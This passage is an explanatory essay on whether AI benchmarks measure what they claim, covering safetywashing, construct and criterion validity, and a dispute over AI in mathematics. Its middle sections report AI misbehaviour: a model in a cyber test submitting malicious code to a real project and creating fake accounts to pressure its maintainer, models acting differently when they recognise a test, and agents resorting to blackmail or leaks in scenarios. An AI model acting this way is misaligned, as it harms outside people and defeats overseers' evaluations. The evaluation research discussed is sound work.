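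A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot at all does need that group, and its members should be free to do whatever they would do without the chatbot. The service should also choose an outcome that matches its aim. If it wants to send people to the right place for treatment, the Chinese trial supports a gain of about 6 points for respiratory cases, not the 27 points that people gained on diagnosis.

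Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates AI, told CNA that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case. They know more about their own symptoms, but they may be frightened or in pain. A health service could measure the effect on real patients by first offering the chatbot in some randomly chosen areas and comparing how often patients there and elsewhere go to the wrong place for care.

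Sometimes no user is involved. If a hospital's software sends complete patient records to a model and no doctor discusses the case with it, testing the model alone on similar records answers a question much closer to the hospital's.

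## Safety benchmarks that track general ability

Developers use safety benchmarks to show, for example, that a model is truthful or hard to misuse. But if models that know more and reason better nearly always score higher on these benchmarks, a rising score may only mean that models are becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how often safety benchmarks have this problem. The title refers to presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

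They were checking what is called discriminant validity in psychological testing, the degree to which a test does not merely track some other construct. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are outdated, but other researchers have since applied the same idea to newer models and to AI agents.

### From twelve benchmarks to one score

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most across models. This sum was each model's capability score, and it accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the 12 benchmarks.

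They then compared how the capability score and each safety benchmark ranked the models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1 and opposite rankings give −1. If a safety test ranks five models in the same order as capability, but swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, the correlation is 0.8.

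The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlated with capability at that level was no more distinct from it than the capability benchmarks were from each other. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.4 as low. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
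|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
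| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The contrast between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI suggests one reason. More capable models were better at recognizing what was ethical in ETHICS, but they behaved somewhat worse in the MACHIAVELLI games.

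The WMDP score is a model's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge, reversed so that lower accuracy gives a higher score. Its correlation with general capability is −0.88, which is as strong as 0.88, so ranking models by it is nearly the same as ranking them from least to most capable. Ren and colleagues did not count this as safetywashing, because a developer can't improve the score by making a model more capable. One would also expect a negative correlation from such a test. But anyone who read the score as a measure of general safety would conclude that the weakest models were the safest.

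With only 26 models, the middling correlations are uncertain, though those above 0.8 are much safer to rely on. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The interval for Discrim-Eval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the two correlations may not really differ. Several models also came from the same families, which makes the true uncertainty wider than these intervals.

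### A measure that mixes two things

The results for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show how a safety measure can end up tracking capability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If C is the stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the score splits into two parts:

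Brier score = E[(p − C)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

The first part is the calibration error. The second depends only on the model's accuracy and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100 percent.

Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always says it is 60 percent sure. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 90 percent of the time and always says it is certain. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is much better, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. In the study, models' Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96. The square root of the first term correlated with accuracy at only 0.20, so in this case researchers can fix the problem by dropping the second term.

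The Brier score works for comparing two calibration methods on the same model if neither changes the model's accuracy, but Ren and colleagues doubted that people would keep to such restrictions. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes a set of questions whose text makes the answer clear. Scores on that set had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. These questions were meant only as a point of comparison for the ambiguous ones, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported scores on them as a safety metric.

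### What later studies added

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied safety benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the models' safety scores with their scores on two tests of knowledge. In one safety benchmark, R-Judge, models label records of an agent's work as safe or unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge and MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, was 0.76 on R-Judge's main metric, F1, but only 0.16 on the share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe. Whether R-Judge appears to track capability therefore depends on the metric, even for the same models and records.

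The main metric has another fault. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that calls everything unsafe gets

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

which beats five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Among the first seven models, those better at recognizing safe records tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The correlation of −0.64 looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but with 18 models it was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

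Safety tests with the same label may also rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label usually rank models similarly, but safety tests labeled "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" often do not. Some pairs of these safety tests have correlations near or below zero. The study does not attribute this to bad construction, since a word like "bias" can cover several properties. A developer's bias score may therefore measure a different property from the one a customer has in mind.

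### Whether capability makes models safer

A high correlation does not prove that a safety benchmark measures only capability. More capable models may really be more truthful, in which case a good test of truthfulness should correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that if a property improves as models grow, safety researchers should work on problems that growth will not solve.

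That is reasonable advice for someone allocating research money, who can expect the score to rise whichever explanation is right. But someone deciding whether to trust a model needs to know which one is right, and can't learn that from the correlation between the two scores. They need to measure something outside the test, such as the share of the model's answers in everyday use that contain no false statements.

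Suppose that, across many models, a truthfulness test has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.6 with truthfulness in use. Let r be the correlation between the test and truthfulness in use. The partial correlation, which measures how well the test predicts truthfulness among equally capable models, is

(r − 0.8 × 0.6) / √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)] = (r − 0.48) / 0.48

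If r is 0.48, the partial correlation is zero. More capable models are more truthful, but the test tells a buyer nothing beyond the capability score. If r is 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.46, and the test is useful even though its correlation with capability is 0.8. If capability were unrelated to truthfulness in use and r were also zero, the test would measure capability but not the truthfulness the buyer cares about.

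Wang and colleagues made this kind of adjustment, but compared scores with results on other tests rather than with real use. After they adjusted for knowledge, AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with refusing harmful requests in a separate jailbreak test. This is evidence that AgentHarm measures something besides knowledge, although the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the result does not extend to safety in general.

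*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests a check that requires fewer resources. Researchers could give a model different personality traits and see whether its safety score changes while its capability score stays the same. If it does, the safety score depends on something other than capability, though not necessarily on safety. For example, a model with a very cautious personality might score better by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones.

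Even a strong correlation between capability and safe behavior in use would not show that one causes the other, because newer models are usually more capable and may also have had more safety training. Researchers could test this by comparing models of different sizes that had the same safety training. *Safetywashing* provides some indirect evidence from 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as chatbots. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.70 with capability among these models too, so the extra training can't fully explain the correlation.

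Greater capability clearly does not improve every safety property. In Wang and colleagues' study, the more knowledgeable models were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary signs of the same pattern in several other benchmarks. It also notes that agents often recognize an action as unsafe and take it anyway. A more capable model may therefore be both more truthful and more dangerous.

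### Behavior in a test and behavior in use

A benchmark that separates safety from capability still measures how a model behaves during a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, points out that safety benchmarks rely on the unstated assumption that the model would behave the same way in use. The assumption fails if the model recognizes the test and changes its behavior, much as Hamming's navy captains prepared for scheduled inspections.

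There is experimental evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. A model behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the difference is unlikely to be a coincidence.

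The problem became practical after an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but AISI had left internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, with its usual cyber safeguards turned off.

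In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how common this behavior was by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. When a model did not try, they read its written reasoning to see why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
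|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The later Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the later models were better behaved or better at recognizing the test.

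A simple formula shows why the lower rate doesn't settle the matter. Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognizes the test, r₁ its attack rate in those runs, and r₀ its attack rate in the others. The measured rate is

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose a model recognizes 90 of 100 scenarios and never attacks in those, but attacks in one of the other ten. Its measured rate is 1 percent, while the estimate of r₀ is 10 percent. If it had attacked in none of the ten, r₀ could still be as high as 26 percent, because a model with that rate would complete ten runs without attacking about 5 percent of the time. If it had recognized every scenario, the test would provide no estimate of r₀, just as one year's records could not show the effect of a housing shortage that every resident shared.

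Nobody knows *a* exactly, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. The scenarios it recognizes may also differ in other ways from those it does not. Comparing attack rates between the two groups therefore provides weaker evidence than an experiment that changes recognition directly.

### Errors in the other direction

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it believes its actions have no consequences. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32 percent may be higher than it would be on the real internet.

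A model's belief that nothing is real is a poor reason to dismiss what it does. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated, partly because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in one.

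They also replayed the incident with simulated tools, starting from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone, but it still continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a benchmark that tests whether models can recognize harmful actions, much as ETHICS tests moral judgments.

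The replay is also a reason not to rely too heavily on low rates in the 100 scenarios. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 had rates of 1 percent or less there, yet all three frequently continued the attack in the replay. Only Opus 5.5 did not, and the researchers thought this might be partly because it suspected a test more often. The replay begins after most of the practical obstacles have been removed, which may be why GPT-5.5 did so much worse in it. Its rate of zero in the scenarios was probably due in part to a lack of ability.

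Anthropic's own replays were more favorable to the other models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Because the results depend so much on the setup, no single rate can represent how a model behaves in general.

More realistic tests would help, because the model would suspect a test less often and researchers would have more runs from which to estimate r₀. Anthropic cautions that simulated deployments are never perfect copies of real ones. Records of real use avoid that problem, but serious misbehavior may be rare. If a model seriously misbehaved once in 10,000 tasks, investigators would need to check about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case.

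## How to check that a benchmark measures what is claimed

People who design psychological and educational tests study part of the wrong-question problem under the name "construct validity", the degree to which a test measures what its developers say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the original theory in 1955, and AI researchers have recently begun applying it to benchmarks.

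Construct validity depends on whether a test measures what it is said to measure, while Kimball's error depends on what someone decides with the result. The school district's vocabulary test may measure vocabulary well and still be the wrong test for choosing a comprehension program. A mislabeled test can also lead to a good decision. If a "reasoning" benchmark mostly measures how much text a model has memorized, a publisher could still use it to choose a good model for identifying quotations.

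### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct by its place in a nomological network, a set of expected relations among constructs and things we can observe. Suppose a theory predicts that people who reason well also have good working memories, but that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence. A researcher gives a group of people two reasoning tests, a working memory test and an emotional intelligence test. The results fit the theory if the reasoning tests correlate at 0.8 with each other, 0.5 with memory and 0.05 with emotional intelligence. The high correlations are evidence of convergent validity, and the low one is evidence of discriminant validity. If one reasoning test correlated at 0.7 with emotional intelligence, either the test or the theory would need to change.

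Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane argued that researchers should validate how scores are interpreted and used. On this view, the same test can be valid for one use and invalid for another, and a bolder claim needs more evidence. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) draws on both and treats its scores as a record of performance on the questions rather than of underlying competence, a narrower claim that is easier to defend.

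Denny Borsboom and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2004. The construct has to exist, and differences in it have to cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury.

These accounts lead to different checks when a model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training. Someone who follows Borsboom would check whether reasoning or memory produced the model's answers. Someone who follows Cronbach and Meehl would compare the scores with those on other tests of reasoning, and would notice the leak only if it changed the correlations. For Kane, a score affected by the leak would still show how many questions the model got right, but would be poor evidence of how well it does on new ones.

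### Whether networks suit language models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best of the three for language models. He considers Borsboom's too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal property. Researchers who study models' internals have found mechanisms for narrow abilities and concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for reasoning as a whole. He considers Messick and Kane's account too thin, because it explains how to justify a conclusion about reasoning but not what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

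Freiesleben wants researchers to draw the network before they build a benchmark. They could start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which treats reasoning as a weighted combination of narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. They would build and validate a benchmark for each task, combine the scores, and check whether the result correlates with memory and other abilities as the theory predicts. This should be easier with models than with people, because researchers can run any number of tests on the same models.

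However, the theory's predictions may not hold for models. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. But among the models that Ren and colleagues tested, even scores on a benchmark of moral judgments correlated at 0.82 with general capability, so a researcher would probably find a strong correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence too. Freiesleben accepts that models may need a different network, but he thinks researchers should often doubt the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. Here, that advice could lead them to discard two good benchmarks, since larger models may really be better at both.

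Correlations depend on differences between models, so they also can't reveal a fault that all the models share. If leaked answers add 10 points to every model's score, every score is too high, but the correlations stay the same.

Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that the expected correlations are still necessary, because they should appear if a construct does cause the scores. That is a good reason to reject benchmarks whose scores lack them. Finding them is much weaker evidence that a benchmark measures the construct, because a difference in model size can also make two sets of scores rise together.

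The network account is least useful to someone who has to make a decision. A researcher can show that a benchmark measures reasoning without learning whether a particular job requires reasoning. Freiesleben says his approach would benefit from Messick and Kane's ideas if attention shifts to the legal and ethical implications of scores, but scores already have such implications. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, quotes a provision of the European Union's AI Act under which benchmarks can help determine whether a model poses a systemic risk. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) observes that leaderboard positions influence investment and purchasing. Kane's account is closer to Kimball's concern for these uses because it starts with the claim that someone wants to base on the score. A network can then provide evidence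 for part of that claim.

### How 445 benchmarks were made

Many benchmark developers do less than any of these accounts requires. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, drawn from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search found 2,189 papers about benchmarks and language models, GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, and 29 experts selected the final 445. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was meant to measure, how its developers chose and scored the tasks, and what the developers claimed about the results.

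| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8 percent) were contested, so only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. A benchmark for "harmlessness", for example, depends on what its developers consider harmful.

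Developers used only easily obtained data for 12.3 percent of the benchmarks and relied partly on such data for another 27.0 percent, or 39.3 percent in total. The paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0 percent and so understate the problem. Easily obtained data can be unrepresentative in ways that are hard to notice. For example, students take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

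The lack of statistical tests matters when scores are close. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions and score 83 and 80 percent. If they differ on 40 questions, the higher-scoring model gets 23 of these right and the other gets 17. Two equally good models would split 40 questions at least that unevenly about 43 percent of the time.

The review's figures are approximate. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers separately, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that is the same as agreeing 76 percent of the time. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. A developer who gave no evidence of validity may still have made a valid benchmark.

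Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define what they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of reused data, prepare for leaked answers, compare models statistically, analyze errors, and justify the benchmark's validity.

Bean and colleagues apply these checks to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its developers wrote new problems and reported results over several runs. They said the problems required both reading comprehension and logic but did not measure the two separately. They also kept no secret set of questions, and models later did significantly worse on similar new problems, which suggests that answers had leaked. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that its developers should have explained how the problems relate to logical reasoning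 more broadly.

A benchmark could meet all eight recommendations and still be wrong for a particular buyer. Developers can explain how a benchmark relates to real applications, but they can't know every decision that people will base on it. For example, a school looking for a mathematics tutor would also need to know whether the model can explain a mistake to a child.

### Separating ability from size

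Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so a statistical analysis of many benchmarks may find a "general ability" that is mostly a measure of size. Kearns proposed a structured capabilities model to deal with this. Ordinary factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer a few abilities from many test scores, assumes that

scores = L × abilities + error

where L is a table of weights showing how much each ability contributes to each score. Kearns added a second equation:

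abilities = w × log(size) + remainder

Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and w is how strongly each ability depends on size. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in ability. The error term accounts for the quirks of each test, such as confusing instructions.

Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for guessing. If c is the score that a model would get by guessing and B is its actual score, the transformed score is based on

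log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

Kearns used the results of 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice tasks that includes detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of tests on open models. On questions with two options, the analysis treats a rise in accuracy from 75 to 90 percent as equal to a rise from 90 to 97 percent.

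Ordinary factor analysis of the original scores found one dominant ability that accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tests shared. After the scores were transformed and model size was added to the analysis, the three largest abilities accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concluded that the dominant ability was a proxy for size. But transforming the scores without adding size gave almost the same split, 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant ability. Adding size improved the fit on two measures that penalize complexity and worsened it on four others. The three abilities still rise with size, which is reasonable if larger models are more able, but it means the method does not measure ability independently of size.

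To test how well his method predicts scores, Kearns left out one of the 19 tasks at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the missing task to learn how scores depended on those abilities, then predicted the highest 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the best existing method and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. A model's results on similar tasks are therefore much more useful for predicting its score than its size alone.

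The improvement over the existing method is less certain. The new method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but about 70 percent of the average gain comes from one task, which involved working out when a person was free. Kearns reports that the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That figure comes from a test for separate samples, although both methods predicted the same 19 tasks. A paired test on the published errors gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

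The missing tasks came from the same benchmark as the others and had the same multiple-choice format, although Kearns describes the predictions as generalizing to new benchmarks. He acknowledges that these tasks are contrived and that the results may not apply to open-ended questions. The experiment shows that scores on some puzzles predict scores on others, but it doesn't show that they predict performance on useful work.

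### When a proxy is good enough

Someone who only needs to choose a model might not care which abilities produce its scores. If the scores predict an outcome that matters, the questions don't have to resemble the work the model will do. This is the strongest defense of proxies, and it relies on criterion validity, which is how well test scores predict such an outcome.

Suppose a company wants one of ten models to answer customers' emails. On average the models satisfy 60 percent of customers, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Scores on a trivia quiz that has nothing to do with customer service correlate at 0.8 with customer satisfaction. If both follow normal distributions, the top scorer among ten models will be about 1.54 standard deviations above average on the quiz. Choosing it should therefore raise satisfaction by 0.8 × 1.54 × 5 ≈ 6.2 points.

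The company could instead run a short trial with real emails. If the trial's reliability is 0.5, its results correlate at 0.71 with true satisfaction, and choosing the winner gains about 5.4 points. The quiz still leads to the better choice, even though it measures the wrong thing.

Some evidence supports using benchmark scores for prediction. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from those already available. Its error falls quickly as more scores become available. Developers could use it to save money on testing, but it only predicts other benchmark scores, and leaked answers could raise both the available scores and the ones being predicted without making the model more useful.

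Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested criterion validity more directly by comparing 23 models from six families on four well-known common-sense benchmarks and on eight tasks that require reasoning about social situations, time, the physical world or what people mean in context. They tested whether benchmark scores predicted task results, leaving out each family in turn and predicting its results from the others so that the predictions would not depend on similarities within a family. The scores were consistently useful for predicting only a few of the eight tasks. Revised versions of the benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order and predicted the tasks no better, so correcting a benchmark's questions may not make it better at predicting performance on other tasks.

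*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles were not necessarily more popular. This is evidence against using puzzle scores to predict popularity. It is little evidence about whether the scores predict, for example, how well a model does research, because votes are only a proxy for research ability.

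A benchmark can also predict well across all models and poorly among the ones a buyer is considering. If the correlation across all models is r, and the finalists' scores have only a fraction u of the usual standard deviation, the correlation among the finalists is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes the outcomes are equally scattered around the same straight line at every score. With r = 0.8 and u = 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.32. A company can therefore use the quiz to reject weak models but should not rely on it to choose between the two best. This may partly explain why two models that roughly tied on Epoch's index differed by 17 points on its real work.

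Bean and colleagues point out that Goodhart's law can also weaken the prediction, even when everyone acts in good faith. If researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, those techniques will gradually become specialized for it. A correlation of 0.8 among last year's models may not hold for this year's, so the company should check it again before relying on it.

### From a score to a decision

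One of Freiesleben's examples is using reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms. Suppose a model answers 92 percent of 500 reasoning questions correctly, and a tax firm is considering letting it prepare simple returns without an accountant checking them. The firm has to make five inferences.

| Inference | Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| From 92% on the test to about 92% on all such questions | The questions are representative and the answers did not leak | Use new, private questions |
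| From the questions to reasoning ability | Success depends on reasoning and little else | Reword the questions and compare other reasoning tests |
| From reasoning ability to correct returns | Reasoning is the main thing the returns require | Have the model prepare past returns |
| From correct returns to a better service | The model's mistakes do not cost more than it saves | Compare total costs with those of accountants |
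| From a better service this year to deployment | The firm has the right aim, and future returns will be similar | Consult clients and keep checking a sample |

Only part of the first inference is easy to check with statistics. With 500 questions, the margin of sampling error is about 2.4 points. If the model had seen some of the answers, the firm could not use that margin to judge how well the model would do on new questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares such exposure to giving a student the questions before an exam.

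Even if the 92 percent figure is accurate, the share of returns that the model gets entirely right can be much lower. If a return requires ten decisions and the model gets each one right 92 percent of the time, only 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43 percent of returns will have no mistakes, assuming the mistakes are independent. If they are concentrated in a few difficult returns, more of the others will be correct. The firm can measure the actual share by testing the model on past returns that its accountants have completed and checked.

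Suppose this trial finds mistakes in 10 percent of the returns, at an average cost of $1,000 each. If running the model costs $5 per return, the average total is $105 per return. An accountant charges $200 and makes mistakes that cost another $20 on average, for a total of $220, so the model looks much cheaper. But suppose that one return in 500 also contains a disastrous mistake costing $100,000. This raises the model's average cost by $200, to $305. A trial of 300 returns would include no such mistake about 55 percent of the time.

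An average score can hide leaked answers, variation in the quality of responses, and catastrophic errors. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) suggests that these problems help explain why models that do well on benchmarks sometimes fail in business.

The trial on past returns tests the work directly, so if the firm could run a large enough trial for every kind of return, it would not need to know whether the model "reasons". But next year's tax law may include rules that no past return can test. Evidence that the model reasons well would then give the firm a reason to expect it to handle those rules, so constructs such as reasoning are useful even to people who care only about results.

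The last inference depends on the firm having chosen the right aim. Its owners may want lower costs while its clients want someone who can explain their taxes, and more data about the model would not settle that disagreement.

### A dispute over what mathematics is for

Mathematicians had a similar disagreement in September 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. The problem concerns equations for fluid flow, and the model proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, thousands of AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours.

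Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, they wrote, the solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. They feared that companies racing to solve problems as a benchmark would produce true statements faster than anyone could understand them.

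Here the answered question is whether a mathematical statement is true, while the signatories' intended question is whether people understand mathematics better. Answering the first usually meant progress on the second, because people could rarely prove a difficult theorem without understanding something new. A machine can now produce the proof before people gain that understanding, so a solved problem is weaker evidence that anyone has learned something.

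In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) give a philosophical argument for a similar view, that even a formally certified answer is not a full solution unless mathematicians can understand and use the proof. OpenAI had supplied a computer-checked proof and a written one. But the written proof ran to 166 pages and had little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide, according to an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times as *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

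Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medalist, refused to sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a lot from attempting problems. As a boy he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him when he later studied the subject. He objects to ranking understanding first for everyone. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand things, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he does not want to tell many of his colleagues that their temperament is wrong.

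Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, went further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully absorbed. For example, the proof classifying finite simple groups is too long for any one person to master. He also thinks that truth can be valuable without understanding, just as people benefit from satellite navigation without knowing how to calculate longitude. An engineer who needs to know whether an equation has a certain property can use a correct proof that nobody can explain.

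In the same article, the mathematician Levent Doğan agrees with the signatories about understanding but says that mathematicians have long rewarded output. Departments count papers, and postdocs compete on their publication lists. If the number of proved statements is a bad proxy, it was already causing trouble before AI companies adopted it. Persuading the companies to stop using it would therefore leave part of the problem in place, though this does not refute the declaration.

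Other mathematicians think the two aims can be compatible. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argues that people can deepen their understanding even as producing interesting mathematics depends less on that understanding. He also warns that human understanding could stall if academic institutions do not adapt. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics but does not want to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

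An open problem gives unusually good evidence of how capable a model is, because the complete answer cannot have leaked if nobody knew it. AI companies that use open problems for this purpose are therefore not necessarily making an error of the third kind. They would be making one if they concluded from the same result that mathematicians' understanding has grown equally fast.

The signatories mainly object to the effects of using problems in this way. Messick counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity, so for him the objection would be relevant to whether the benchmark is valid. For Borsboom it would not, because a test can measure ability correctly and still do harm.

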